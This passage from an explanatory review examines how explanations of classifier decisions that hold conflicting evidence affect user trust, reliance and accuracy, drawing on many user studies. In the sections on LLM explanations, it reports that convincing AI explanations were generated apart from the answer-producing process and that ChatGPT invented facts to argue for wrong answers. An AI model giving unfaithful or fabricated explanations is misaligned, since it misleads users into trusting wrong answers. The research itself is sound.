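Leaving out factors can also annoy people. When a conservative explanation omitted a feature that participants expected to see, they liked it less (5.05 compared with 5.86) and considered it less complete (4.84 compared with 5.76). At least three quarters of participants missed the buying price when it was left out. Dropping every unimportant factor can therefore make an explanation less satisfying, even if it's easier to read.

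For case B, the fever's +2.4 outweighs the total opposition of 2.1, so this method would give fever as the only main reason and concede only the vaccination. Here is how three of the schemes would treat the same four contributions:

| | High fever (+2.4) | Muscle aches (+0.9) | Vaccination (−1.6) | Out of season (−0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biran and McKeown | Normal evidence | Left out | Normal counter-evidence | Exceptional counter-evidence |
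| Maruf and colleagues, conservative | Main reason | Left out | Concession | Left out |
| Sorting by sign only | First reason | Second reason | Caveat | Caveat |

A reader would see one reason against two in the first scheme, one against one in the second, and two against two in the third. Researchers who used only one scheme in a user study could easily mistake an effect of its wording for an effect of opposing factors.

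### Labels for whole cases

A bank might also want to show staff a label for the kind of case before they read the details. No published study seems to have tested such labels with users, so the following scheme is only an illustration. It uses the conflict score for the factors alone.

- Divided factors: the conflict score is at least 0.5, which means that at least a quarter of the evidence mass goes against the decision.
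- One decisive factor: the conflict score is below 0.5, and one supporting contribution makes up more than half of the mass.
- Several agreeing factors: all other cases.

This sorts the bank's clearest cases sensibly. Applicant A has one decisive factor, B has divided factors, and P has several agreeing factors, because P's four similar factors all favour approval.

Near the cut-offs, however, a tiny difference can change the label. For example, a lender with a baseline and threshold of 0 might have two applicants, one with contributions of +2.0, +0.9 and −0.9 and the other with +2.0, +0.9 and −1.0. Their conflict scores are 0.47 and 0.51, so the first is labelled "one decisive factor" and the second "divided factors". Yet their chances of repayment are 88% and 87%, and a loan officer who saw the full lists would probably treat them alike. The lender could leave cases near a cut-off unlabelled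 so that such a small difference never replaces one label with another.

Some cut-offs also depend on other people's cases. Opoku and Banahene propose sending a fixed share of cases to a human reviewer, starting with those whose evidence is most conflicted or unstable. If the bank similarly labelled the most conflicted fifth of each month's applications "divided", the same application could get a different label depending on who else applied that month.

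Even when a case is far from a cut-off, its label omits a lot of information. Cases B and D would both have "divided factors", although B has a probability of 77% and D only 52.5%. Without a minimum evidence mass, case C would have "one decisive factor", because its +0.06 is more than half of its very small evidence mass. Applicant C would also have "one decisive factor", but adding the −0.8 for the bank's baseline and threshold would change the label to "divided factors".

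The word "decisive" is also a problem, because people may take it to mean that the decision would have been different without that factor. A's credit history is decisive in this sense, but so are both B's credit history and B's income, even though B is the applicant with "divided factors". Removing either one would lower B's score from 3.0 to below the threshold of 1.6.

### Why a label can feel like an explanation

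A whole-case label adds no information to a full list of contributions, because it is calculated from them. It may still make users feel they understand the decision better.

In *The explanatory effect of a label*, Giffin, Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo (2017) found that even a made-up name for a tendency can make an explanation more satisfying. In their first experiment, 160 adults read about a person who behaved oddly, such as a man who took a painting from his office after a colleague jokingly told him to. Half read that he had a tendency to imitate others and obey commands. The other half read that he had "Depathapy", followed by the same description of the tendency. The name raised the average satisfaction rating from 3.40 to 4.40 out of 7. In a second experiment, which called the tendency a "condition" in both versions, the name raised the rating from 3.58 to 4.39.

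People seemed to assume that a name refers to an underlying cause. When participants in a third experiment were told that the condition caused the behaviour, the difference shrank (4.08 compared with 3.74). Users might similarly assume that "divided factors" refers to something about the applicant, such as an unstable financial situation, when it only describes how the model's numbers add up.

Familiar labels may have a stronger effect. In *Explaining without Information*, Hemmatian and Sloman found that people rated explanations as less comprehensive and less natural when the label was not in common use, whether or not the explanation contained real information. "Typical evidence" uses ordinary words, so it might seem more informative than an invented term such as "Type 2 case", even if users learned equally little from both.

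A satisfying label can do harm because satisfaction and comprehension often don't rise together. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) describes work by Chromik and colleagues in which people felt they understood a model after reading its explanations, yet predicted its decisions poorly. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), the explanations that people rated most helpful for understanding how an AI reached its answer had been generated independently of the process that produced the answer. The more convincing the explanations were, the worse people became at spotting wrong answers. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) notes that some types of explanation help people predict a model's output, while others make no difference or are associated with worse predictions.

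Categories can sometimes help comprehension. In *Features of Explainability* (2022), people answered questions about categorical features, such as gender or how full someone's stomach was, more accurately than questions about continuous ones, such as weight. Their accuracy also improved between the training and testing phases for categorical features, but not for continuous ones. However, these categories described the input itself, so people only needed to know the category. To predict whether the bank would still approve applicant B with an average income, someone has to know how much income contributed, and the category "divided factors" does not include that information.

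An experiment could separate the two effects by showing all participants the same list of contributions with either no label, the label "divided factors" or the label "Type 2 case". If both labels raised perceived understanding and neither improved predictions, the benefit would come from having a name. For a fair test, researchers would also ask participants whether anything counted against the decision, since "divided factors" is best suited to helping them answer that question.

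## Is lower trust in a divided case a fault or the right response?

If a study found that users trust a decision less when strong factors oppose it, that would be a problem only if the decision deserved more trust than they gave it. A doctor should be less confident in a diagnosis with a 55% chance of being right than in one with a 95% chance, and an explanation works well if it helps the doctor match confidence to those chances.

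But divided evidence does not in itself make a decision more likely to be wrong. Cases A and B both have a probability of 77%, although only B has strong evidence on both sides. A well-calibrated classifier is right in about 77 of every 100 diagnoses it puts at 77%. If this is true of cases like B, users have no reason to lower the 77% because of the counter-evidence. The classifier has already subtracted that evidence, so they would be counting it twice.

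A classifier can be well calibrated on average and still be overconfident about divided cases. For example, a hospital might have records of 200 diagnoses that a classifier made with 77% confidence, half with one-sided evidence and half with divided evidence. If 84 of the one-sided diagnoses and 70 of the divided ones were correct, the classifier was right 77% of the time overall, but doctors would still be right to trust the divided diagnoses less. Anyone with records of past outcomes can check for this pattern, and researchers should probably do so before they study users' trust, because otherwise they can't tell whether a fall in trust was a mistake.

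Users may also know something the classifier doesn't. If case B is the flu patient, a doctor who knows that the recorded vaccination never took place should become more confident, because the evidence against flu shrinks by 1.6. A doctor who suspects a faulty thermometer should give up the diagnosis, because the score falls to −1.2 without the fever. Both doctors have a reason to doubt a particular factor, and conflict between factors isn't enough to give them one.

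Lower trust also has to lead to better decisions. A user who ignores the advice in cases like B does better only if they are right more than 77% of the time on their own. In cases C and D, where the probability is 52.5%, they need to be right only more than 52.5% of the time, and some classifiers leave such cases to a person. Users may still struggle with these cases, because Zhang and colleagues found that people had more trouble judging cases in which the model had low confidence.

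*Supporting High-Uncertainty Decisions through AI and Logic-Style Explanations* (Cau, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2023) uses "appropriate trust" to mean appropriate reliance. By that standard, the same fall in trust can help or harm. Suppose a classifier gives yes-or-no advice on 100 divided cases and is right in 80. A user who would otherwise follow the advice 90 times follows it only 70 times after seeing the divided explanations.

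| | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Wrong advice rejected | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fall | 72 | 18 | 2 | 74 |
| After a fall spread evenly over all cases | 56 | 14 | 6 | 62 |
| After a fall mostly on wrong advice | 68 | 2 | 18 | 86 |

The user follows the advice 20 fewer times in both of the last two rows, and a trust questionnaire might show no difference between them. But the number of correct decisions falls by 12 in one row and rises by 12 in the other. A study that reports only that divided explanations lowered trust therefore doesn't show whether they did harm.

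### When understanding lowers trust

Some good reasons to distrust a model have little to do with its accuracy. Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025), in *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, gave non-experts explanations of loan recommendations from a biased model. On test data, the model recommended loans for 24% of men and 1.4% of women.

In one of the experiments, one group saw standard charts of how the model's output would change if a single feature changed, so they had to work out for themselves how much each feature mattered. Another group saw the same charts, but moving the mouse over a chart also showed the model's output and the direction and size of the feature's effect. Each group had about 75 people.

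The more explicit charts improved comprehension by 0.68 standard deviations, a medium-sized effect. But they also increased perceived bias by 0.22 standard deviations and lowered stated trust by 0.26.

Perceived bias seems to explain much of this. In a separate comparison of six existing types of chart, with 438 participants, those who understood the model better also tended to trust it less (r = −0.28). Once the researchers took perceived bias into account, comprehension no longer predicted trust. Two further experiments support this interpretation:

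- People trusted a fairer model more than the biased one when both came with the same clear type of chart (a difference of 0.44 standard deviations). The fairer model was slightly less accurate, at 79.0% compared with 81.4%.
- When the model stayed the same but the charts became more complicated, people perceived less bias and trusted the model more, by 0.20 standard deviations. Their comprehension hardly changed.

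The drop in trust in the first experiment looks like the right response, because the model did treat women worse. The calibration argument leaves this out, since it is based only on how often the advice is wrong.

The result's meaning for divided evidence is less clear, because the experiment did not vary whether the factors opposed each other. Counter-evidence such as a vaccination isn't a sign that a model is flawed. If an applicant's sex counted against her, however, she might reasonably trust the model less even if it approved her loan. Kaufman and colleagues acknowledge that people may have expected bias as soon as they saw sex among the features.

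### When understanding raises trust

*Can AI Help Explain AI?* seems to point the other way. When charts came with a written explanation, stated trust rose by 0.255 points on a five-point scale. An estimated 0.239 points of this gain, nearly all of it, came through perceived understanding. This estimate is the product of two figures: the text raised perceived understanding by 0.351 points, and each extra point of perceived understanding went with 0.682 points more trust. An earlier study with 63 other people and texts from an older language model gave a similar result.

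This does not prove that people trusted the model because they felt they understood. The researchers varied only whether the text was there, so something else in it could have raised both ratings. They had told the language model to include any relevant accuracy improvements. For example, the text about a circuit-board checker reported that its heatmaps had raised inspectors' balanced accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%. That improvement is a reason to trust the checker even if the reader can't follow the heatmap. The study also didn't test comprehension, so the text may have made people feel that they understood without helping them understand.

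The two studies are compatible, partly because they measured different kinds of understanding. Kaufman and colleagues tested people's comprehension, while participants in the other study rated their own understanding. When Kaufman and colleagues measured both, tested and self-rated understanding were only weakly correlated (r = 0.33).

The studies also differed in what people could discover about the models. People who understood the biased loan model better could see that it used sex. In the other study, people read helpful descriptions of models that mostly looked reasonable. Understanding a model probably has no fixed effect on trust, because the effect depends on what people find out. Feeling that they understand a model may reassure people more consistently.

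A good explanation of a divided case could reassure users by making the decision feel understandable, but also worry them by showing strong counter-evidence. If these effects were about equal, trust would not change. This is one possible reason why Warren and colleagues found no significant difference in trust between one-sided and two-sided explanations. A study would have to measure perceived understanding and comprehension as well as trust to separate the two effects.

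### Do people notice when a model is unsure?

Users can only adjust their trust to the chance of error if they have some way of telling when the model is unsure. Cau, Hauptmann and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of AI and Logic-Style Explanations on Users' Decisions*, tested whether explanations help with this. In one study, 659 people each identified a handwritten digit. In another, 665 people each judged whether a review was good, average or bad. Everyone saw the model's answer without its confidence. Some also got one of three types of explanation:

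- similar examples from the training data
- a highlight over the pixels or words that mattered most
- a written or charted set of reasons, which for reviews was a LIME chart of words that supported or opposed each verdict

The researchers estimated the model's uncertainty by running it many times with random parts switched off.

Participants who were given an explanation recognised only about 22% of the model's uncertain answers as uncertain. They also mistook roughly 15% of its certain answers for uncertain ones.

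Highlights seemed to change people's agreement with the model in the wrong direction. In both studies, people who saw highlights agreed less often when the model was certain and more often when it was uncertain, compared with people who saw no explanation. When the model was uncertain about a review, highlights made the odds of agreement about five times as high. The chart of supporting and opposing words made them 2.7 times as high, and had no significant effect when the model was certain.

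This does not fit well with the idea that people back away from advice because they see evidence on both sides. However, the study did not measure how divided the charts were, and an uncertain answer could have had a fairly one-sided chart. The results also rest on very few cases. Each type of explanation had its own four digits for which the model was certain and four for which it was uncertain, and the researchers chose the reviews in the same way. A few odd digits or reviews could therefore have affected the comparison between types, although they would be unlikely to produce the same reversal for highlights in both studies.

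In their stock-trading study, Cau and colleagues showed the model's confidence as a percentage. The 184 participants had little or no trading experience, and each made four decisions about buying or selling. One decision came with a SHAP table, in which red cells favoured a price rise and blue cells a fall. The others came with a rule, similar past days, or no explanation.

When the model was confident, people made the right decision 52.5% of the time with the SHAP table, 50.5% with the rule, and 43.0% when shown similar days. When it was not confident, they did best with no explanation, at 52.4%. Cau and colleagues suggest that interfaces should explain only confident predictions, because they expect the arguments for uncertain predictions to be weak or contradictory.

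That advice would hide the explanations of many close decisions, and the evidence for it is thin. The researchers chose cases so that the model was right half the time at both levels of confidence. High confidence therefore did not indicate that the model was right, and even the best results were barely above chance. The researchers also did not measure how contradictory the explanations were. Explanations might have quite different effects in real use, where a well-calibrated model would be right more often when it was confident.

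### People in doubt may follow the advice more

People can report less trust in a classifier without following its advice less. In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI* (Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert, 2019), participants decided whether 15 tweets were offensive, first alone and then with a classifier's help. The researchers counted how often participants switched from a correct answer to the classifier's wrong one, and later measured their trust with a questionnaire. The analysis covered 286 people in nine groups, with classifiers of high, medium and very low accuracy.

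These were the results for the most accurate classifier, which was right 97% of the time:

| | Average stated trust | Correct answers given up for wrong advice, as a share of opportunities |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 3.0 | 6% |
| Highlights on words that drove the decision | 2.7 | 36% |
| Highlights on random words | 2.7 | 17% |

People who saw the genuine highlights reported less trust than people who saw none, but followed the classifier's mistakes six times as often. This ratio is rough, because each group had only about 30 people and this classifier was wrong about only one tweet per person. Papenmeier and colleagues describe their measure of behaviour as ambiguous and highly variable. Accuracy had a clearer effect on stated trust, which was lowest for the classifier that was nearly always wrong, whatever explanation people saw.

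The highlights did not show which words counted against the decision, so this was not a test of opposing evidence.

Doubt about a case may itself make people follow the advice. In *How Accurate Does It Feel?* (Papenmeier, Kern and colleagues, 2023), 225 people checked whether sentences described a laptop or a jacket. Some sentences were easy, such as one that asked for pockets and a hood. Others were difficult, and some were impossible to classify, such as "I am going to buy a new cheap one".

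Three invented classifiers each labelled the same ten easy, ten difficult and ten impossible sentences, and each got eight wrong. One made all its mistakes on the easy sentences, one on the difficult ones and one on the impossible ones. The table shows how people responded to each classifier's labels for the group of ten that contained its mistakes. The middle column is a rough estimate of how often they would have agreed with the labels if they had not been influenced by them, based on how other people classified the sentences unaided.

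| Sentences with the mistakes | Expected agreement without influence | Actual agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 20% | 21% |
| Difficult | about 35% | 58% |
| Impossible | about 50% | 67% |

People rejected nearly all the wrong labels on easy sentences, but on the other sentences they agreed with the label much more often than estimated. Several participants said they agreed when either answer seemed possible. If users respond to divided cases in the same way, they could rely on the classifier more when they feel least sure.

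That condition is doubtful, because participants saw no explanations and the researchers did not tell them who or what had chosen the labels. Many of the hard sentences also contained almost no evidence for either product, which made them more like case C than case D. People might behave differently if they saw strong reasons on both sides.

The same study suggests that hard cases can unfairly damage a classifier's reputation. Another invented classifier made no mistakes on the mixed sentences, yet people thought it was significantly less accurate than a perfect classifier that handled only easy ones. A loan officer who sees many doubtful applications might similarly come to distrust a good model. But people were more forgiving of mistakes on hard sentences. All three classifiers that made mistakes were right 73% of the time, but people estimated their accuracy at 66% when the mistakes were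 on easy sentences and 78% when they were on impossible ones.

### Irrelevant material can raise trust

Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, found that adding more to an explanation raised trust, whereas it should lower trust if longer lists of factors put people off. Their deliberately unfair model used only race and gender to predict whether law graduates would pass the bar exam. It predicted that Black men would fail and that everyone else would pass.

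The 83 participants judged eight candidates with this model's help. The first group saw each candidate's profile, the prediction and brief information about the model's origin. The second group also saw accuracy statistics. The model's 93.7% accuracy sounded impressive, but predicting that everyone would pass would have been right 94.8% of the time. The third group saw all of this plus charts comparing the candidate with others and short profiles of similar candidates. All the added information was correct, but none of it helped people judge whether the model was fair.

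People who saw everything agreed with 82.6% of the predictions, compared with 69.5% in the other two groups. A larger share of their mistakes came from following the model. Their average trust score was 25.3, compared with 16.8 in the group that saw least. People who saw least were the most likely to mention a problem with race or gender, but only 12 of 28 did.

This result seriously challenges the view that more factors lower trust, but it is weak evidence about opposing factors. The extra charts did not show contributions, and people could not see any factor counting against the prediction. Some of the material, such as the accuracy figure, may also have been persuasive in itself, although the group that saw the statistics without the other additions did not trust the model significantly more than the first group.

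The contrast with the loan experiment is useful because both models were unfair. Trust fell when Kaufman and colleagues added information about how the model used each feature, but rose when Correll and colleagues added information that left the model's use of race and gender hidden. Trust seems to have depended more on what the information revealed than on how much was given.

Extra material could also hide a real effect of opposing factors. If applicant B's explanation were longer than A's, the added length might raise trust while the opposing factors lowered it, and researchers would see no difference. To test for this, they could show a third group A's explanation with a few accurate facts about the applicant that the model did not use. If these facts raised trust in A, finding no difference between A's original explanation and a longer one for B would not show that people were indifferent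 to the opposing factors.

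## Does showing the case for and against a decision help?

Most explanations include counter-evidence only if the explanation method happens to return some. Several designs deliberately show both sides to help users catch more of the AI's mistakes. In most tests, people who saw both sides followed less wrong advice (over-reliance). But they usually also rejected more correct advice (under-reliance), so their decisions were seldom more accurate overall.

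### Both sides of an uncertain prediction

Showing both sides seems most useful when a prediction is uncertain, because a person may have to make the decision anyway. In *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification*, Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2019) tested whether people can get such cases right from the evidence and counter-evidence alone. One small neural network sorted Amazon reviews into positive and negative, and another sorted abstracts of scientific papers into computer science, mathematics and physics. From each dataset, the researchers chose 100 texts for which the network gave its predicted class a probability below 70%, and half of these predictions were wrong.

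Participants guessed the true class of a text without seeing the text itself. They saw the predicted class, the probability of each class, and up to three words or phrases each for and against the prediction. The researchers presented the opposing items as evidence for the other classes rather than labelling them "counter-evidence". A correct guess scored 1 if the participant was confident and 0.5 if not, and a wrong guess lost the same amount. Someone who always chose the predicted class with the same confidence would average 0.

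The table gives the average scores for nine ways of choosing the words or phrases. LRP and DeepLIFT trace the network's output back through its layers to the words, Grad-CAM-Text uses gradients, and the decision trees imitate the last part of the network.

| | Reviews, all | Reviews, network wrong | Abstracts, all | Abstracts, network wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 0.05 | −0.43 | 0.01 | −0.30 |
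| Random phrases | −0.01 | −0.55 | 0.02 | −0.25 |
| LIME (words) | 0.02 | −0.45 | −0.02 | −0.34 |
| LRP (words) | −0.02 | −0.54 | −0.06 | −0.44 |
| LRP (phrases) | 0.08 | −0.43 | 0.17 | −0.26 |
| DeepLIFT (words) | −0.03 | −0.53 | −0.08 | −0.44 |
| DeepLIFT (phrases) | 0.05 | −0.49 | 0.02 | −0.30 |
| Grad-CAM-Text (phrases) | 0.05 | −0.42 | 0.06 | −0.45 |
| Decision trees (phrases) | 0.10 | −0.40 | −0.11 | −0.50 |

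Most scores were close to what people would have got by always following the network. For reviews, even random words did not do significantly worse than the best method. When the network was wrong, every method had a clearly negative score, so the counter-evidence rarely kept people from making the same mistake.

Single words can mislead without their context. LIME listed "comfortably" as evidence that a kitchen utensil review was positive, but the customer had complained that the handles didn't fit comfortably. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni also suggest that LIME found convincing words on both sides, which left people undecided. LRP's phrases sometimes helped people find the right class even when they were offered as evidence for the wrong one. For one computer science abstract, the network rated physics as more likely, and LRP offered "derive policy gradients" as evidence for physics. The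 participant apparently recognised the phrase as computer science and confidently gave the right answer.

These networks are long out of date. Every participant also saw both sides, so the experiment compares ways of choosing the evidence and doesn't test two-sided explanations against one-sided ones.

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, made that comparison and let people read the whole text. Their adaptive design explains only the predicted class when the AI is confident, and the two most likely classes when it is not. For beer and book reviews, the explanations were highlighted words, chosen with LIME in most groups. For questions from a law school admission test, the researchers wrote a short argument for each answer. Each group had about 100 people.

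The AI was right about 42 of the 50 reviews in each set. The researchers put the cut-off at its median confidence, about 89%, so people in the adaptive groups saw both sides for 25 reviews. Those 25 included seven of the AI's eight mistakes.

None of the explanations made people significantly more accurate than showing only the AI's prediction and confidence. For beer reviews, accuracy was 89% with confidence alone and 88% with one-sided explanations, and adaptive explanations made no significant difference. People seemed to agree with the AI less often on the uncertain reviews when they saw both sides. However, the AI was right about 18 of the 25 uncertain reviews, so anyone equally wary of all of them would have rejected more right answers than wrong ones.

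### Opposing evidence from one model or two

The source of the opposing evidence may matter. In *Dissenting Explanations*, Reingold, Shen and Talati (2023) asked 178 people to judge whether 20 hotel reviews were real or fake, with advice from a classifier that was wrong about eight of them. One group saw only the advice, and a second also saw highlighted words that supported it. A third group saw highlighted words for both sides from the same classifier. The fourth saw the supporting words, then a second classifier's opposite verdict and the words that supported that verdict.

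People who saw only supporting words followed 60.6% of the wrong advice. The figure was almost the same, 59.5%, for people who saw both sides from the same classifier. It was significantly lower, 49.1%, for people shown a second classifier that disagreed, and this group also had the lowest average stated trust.

People relied less on the advice when another source disagreed with it, as Smithson's work on conflict aversion would suggest, but not when one classifier listed evidence on both sides. This suggests that opposing factors may not in themselves put people off. However, the second classifier also highlighted different words, so Reingold and colleagues cannot tell whether the words or the framing made the difference.

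The lower reliance did not make people more accurate. They judged 57.6% of the reviews correctly when the second classifier disagreed and 59.3% when they saw only supporting words, but the difference was not significant. These averages imply that they followed correct advice about 62% of the time when the second classifier disagreed, compared with 73% when they saw only supporting words. This is consistent with research on two-sided messages, which suggests that unanswered objections make any message less persuasive.

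The choice of reviews may also have contributed. The researchers picked reviews on which the two classifiers disagreed, so the disagreement did not help people tell which advice was wrong. In the full test set, the classifiers disagreed on only a tenth of the reviews. Disagreement might be a more useful warning if users saw it only occasionally.

### Arguments written by a language model

A language model can argue for almost any answer, so two-sided explanations are now easy to produce. But these arguments don't show what contributed to the model's own answer, since they may use facts that had no effect on it or that the model made up.

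In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), 80 people in five groups of 16 checked 20 claims each. One group saw only the claims. Each of the other four groups also saw something different: ten passages from Wikipedia, a verdict with an explanation from ChatGPT, both of these, or a contrastive explanation. The contrastive explanation gave one paragraph with a case for the claim being true and another with a case for it being false, but no verdict. The table shows how often people judged the claims correctly when ChatGPT's verdict in the ordinary explanation was right and when it was wrong.

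| | ChatGPT right | ChatGPT wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Passages | 79% | 54% |
| Verdict and explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages, verdict and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Contrastive explanation | 73% | 56% |

Contrastive explanations made people significantly more accurate than ordinary explanations did when ChatGPT was wrong, but significantly less accurate when it was right. ChatGPT was right on 78% of the claims, so overall accuracy with contrastive explanations works out at roughly 69%, compared with the 74% the paper reports for ordinary explanations and 73% for the passages. Even when ChatGPT was wrong, people were not significantly more accurate with contrastive explanations than with the passages.

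In about 42% of cases, people based their judgment on which side had the stronger argument. In another 27%, ChatGPT's supporting and refuting paragraphs pointed to the same answer because it had failed to make a case for the wrong one. At other times, it invented facts to support the wrong answer. One false claim was that Joe Torre ranked third in baseball history for wins as a manager. ChatGPT repeated this as fact in its supporting paragraph but correctly ranked him fifth in its refuting paragraph.

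These figures are for a chatbot from 2023. Newer models presumably get fewer such claims wrong, which makes one-sided explanations safer, but these models may also write a more convincing case for the wrong side.

In May 2026, *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* reported a test of arguments for and against an answer the AI had already given. The 125 participants, all high school graduates, each judged eight answers to hard mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Half of the answers were wrong. Only one of the five groups of 25 saw arguments on both sides. Another group saw the AI's reasoning trace, the text it generates before it answers.

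| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgments | Explanations rated helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% | – |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% | 56.5% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% | 64.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% | 83.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 72.4% |

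People who saw both sides accepted the fewest wrong answers. According to the paper, they were the only group to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones than the group with no explanation. But its figures show the same pattern for people who saw summaries and, by a tiny margin, for those who saw full traces. Each acceptance rate comes from only about 100 judgments, so a gap of seven points could easily be chance, and so could the 11-point gap between one-sided and two-sided arguments.

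People rated the one-sided argument helpful most often, but they also accepted the largest number of wrong answers with it. They rated the full trace helpful least often, but were as accurate with it as with two-sided arguments. When they found a trace helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers, and 56% of their judgments were correct, compared with 67% when they found it unhelpful. With two-sided arguments, people were instead more accurate when they found the explanation helpful (64% of judgments correct) than when they did not (51%).

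Seeing both sides may help most when people have some idea of how to solve the problem. On problems people thought they could solve with more time, those who saw both sides judged correctly 64% of the time, compared with 47% for those who saw only the answer. On problems people said they already knew, those who saw both sides did worse, at 62% compared with 80%. Counter-arguments might lead people to doubt things they know, but these subgroups are small.

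The answers came from DeepSeek R1, a model from early 2025, and the researchers chose them so that half were wrong. Users of current models would rarely see so many mistakes on problems like these.

### Evidence without a recommendation

*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) proposes an approach called evaluative AI, which gives people evidence without advice. Miller imagines two friends with good judgment. Bluster always tells you what to do and then justifies it. Prudence asks what you have in mind and gives you the evidence for and against it, then does the same for any alternative you suggest, but never gives you an answer. Current systems mostly behave like Bluster, and Miller wants them to be more like Prudence.

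The argument for showing evidence for and against each option, instead of a recommendation, draws on research into how experts decide. They use intuition to narrow the possibilities to a few, then look for evidence for and against each. A recommendation can interrupt this process by fixing people's attention on one option, and an explanation defending it makes the others harder to consider. Without a recommendation, people have nothing to follow blindly or reject out of distrust. Miller intends the approach for important, infrequent decisions that people have time to think about.

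With only two classes, however, asking about the second class only reverses the signs of the evidence, so the approach is more useful when there are three or more classes, as in a medical diagnosis.

*Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) reports the first controlled test, which had 302 participants. For each of 12 houses, participants estimated the chances that the price was low, medium or high. The model calculated a weight of evidence for each of six features, such as the age of the house, and its prediction was wrong for half the houses. One group saw the prediction and the evidence for and against it. A second group saw the same evidence without the prediction. The third saw the evidence for and against all three price levels, also without the prediction.

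| | Prediction and its evidence | Evidence for hidden prediction | Evidence for all three prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with wrong predictions | 73.9% | 54.2% | 53.3% |
| Disagreement with right predictions | 17.8% | 41.3% | 24.4% |
| Brier score | 0.290 | 0.295 | 0.267 |

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the probability people gave and the actual outcome, so lower is better. People with evidence for all three prices did significantly better than both other groups, though not by much.

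All three groups saw positive and negative evidence, so this gain did not come from adding counter-evidence. Over-reliance fell in both groups that could not see the prediction, so hiding it seems to account for the fall. Showing the evidence for every price prevented most of the rise in under-reliance. People who saw evidence for only one hidden prediction didn't know which price the evidence referred to, and often ignored it.

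In a follow-up, 95 other people explained their choices. For one house, the evidence was mixed for both a low and a medium price. One participant chose medium because the age of the house counted strongly against a low price, which is the kind of weighing Miller hoped for. For another house, all the evidence supported a medium price, but the true price was high. Everyone who saw the evidence for all three prices chose medium. Showing both sides cannot help much if none of the model's evidence supports the right answer.

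A second test found no benefit. Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, gave 375 people 20 facts about each of four real individuals and asked for the probability that each individual's income was above the median. People in the evaluative AI group could click one button for evidence in favour and another for evidence against. Their average Brier score (lower is better) was 0.230, compared with 0.200 for people without any AI help and 0.173 for people who got only a recommendation. The differences were not significant, and the scores were probably noisy because each person made only four estimates.

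Kornowicz used two options where Le and colleagues used three, and made people ask for the evidence. The model was also right about roughly three quarters of the individuals, compared with half of the cases in Le and colleagues' study. Hiding good advice does more harm than hiding advice that is no better than a coin toss, so the two results may not conflict.

### How often would the AI have to be wrong?

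If a two-sided design raises accuracy by *g* points when the advice is wrong and lowers it by *l* points when the advice is right, it improves accuracy overall only if the share of wrong advice is above *l* / (*g* + *l*). In the fact-checking experiment, contrastive explanations gained 21 points and lost 14, so ChatGPT would have had to be wrong about more than 14 / 35 = 40% of the claims for them to improve accuracy overall.

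| | Gain when advice is wrong | Loss when advice is right | Wrong advice needed | Wrong advice in the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second classifier disagrees (hotel reviews) | 11.5 | 10.5 | 48% | 40% |
| Contrastive explanation (fact-checking) | 21 | 14 | 40% | about 22% |
| Arguments for and against (exam answers) | 11.1 | 6.3 | 36% | 50% |
| Evidence for all options (house prices) | at most 20.6 | 6.6 | at least 24% | 50% |

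These figures compare showing the case for and against a decision with showing a one-sided explanation. The exception is house prices, where the comparison is with showing a prediction and the evidence for it. The gain for house prices is an upper limit because someone who rejects a wrong price may choose another wrong one. All of these figures are rough because the samples were small.

If these break-even points are roughly right, showing both sides of every decision would make users of a good classifier less accurate. A classifier that is right 90% of the time gives wrong advice 10% of the time, which is well below every break-even point in the table. Even for the uncertain reviews in the study by Bansal and colleagues, where 28% of the advice was wrong, the error rate was below most of the break-even points, which fits the lack of any clear gain there.

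The invented cases B and D both have strongly divided evidence. Two-sided arguments would probably do more harm than good for case B, where the classifier has a 23% chance of being wrong, but they might help for case D, where that chance is 47.5%. A low probability that the classifier is right therefore seems a better reason to show two-sided arguments than a high conflict score, although the gains and losses could differ between close cases and the mixtures of cases in these experiments.

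The calculation also gives all mistakes equal weight. With the bank's five-to-one costs and the figures from the fact-checking experiment, showing both sides would reduce the total cost of mistakes if more than about 12% of approvals were wrong.

### Effort and liking

People do not seem to take much longer when they are given the extra evidence. Le and colleagues found no significant difference in time between their three groups, which all averaged about 18 minutes. In the income experiment, people took 52 to 57 seconds per estimate with evidence and 41 seconds without it, and reported about the same mental effort.

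This may be because many people hardly engage with the evidence. In the evaluative AI group, only 63% opened the evidence on both sides for all four individuals. When Kornowicz asked people how they had decided, those without AI help mentioned an average of 3.1 facts about the individuals, while those in the evaluative AI group mentioned 1.6. The evidence may have replaced some of their own thinking, the opposite of what Miller wanted.

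People like the idea of two-sided advice more than they like some explanations that provide it. When Miller described the two friends in a talk to more than 100 people, only three preferred Bluster. But participants in Bansal and colleagues' study were less likely to find explanations useful if the explanations always covered two classes. They were more positive about adaptive explanations written by the researchers. For beer reviews, 70% of people who saw these explanations found the AI's help useful, compared with 57% of people who saw only its confidence. However, the people who saw the explanations were not significantly more accurate.

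In *An approach to Evaluative AI through Large Language Models*, Ermellino, Malandri and colleagues also report favourable ratings for a chatbot that lists the pros, cons and neutral features of each class. About two thirds of the 50 users were satisfied, but each judged only one document, and the study had no comparison group.

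## What else can a system tell the user about a close decision?

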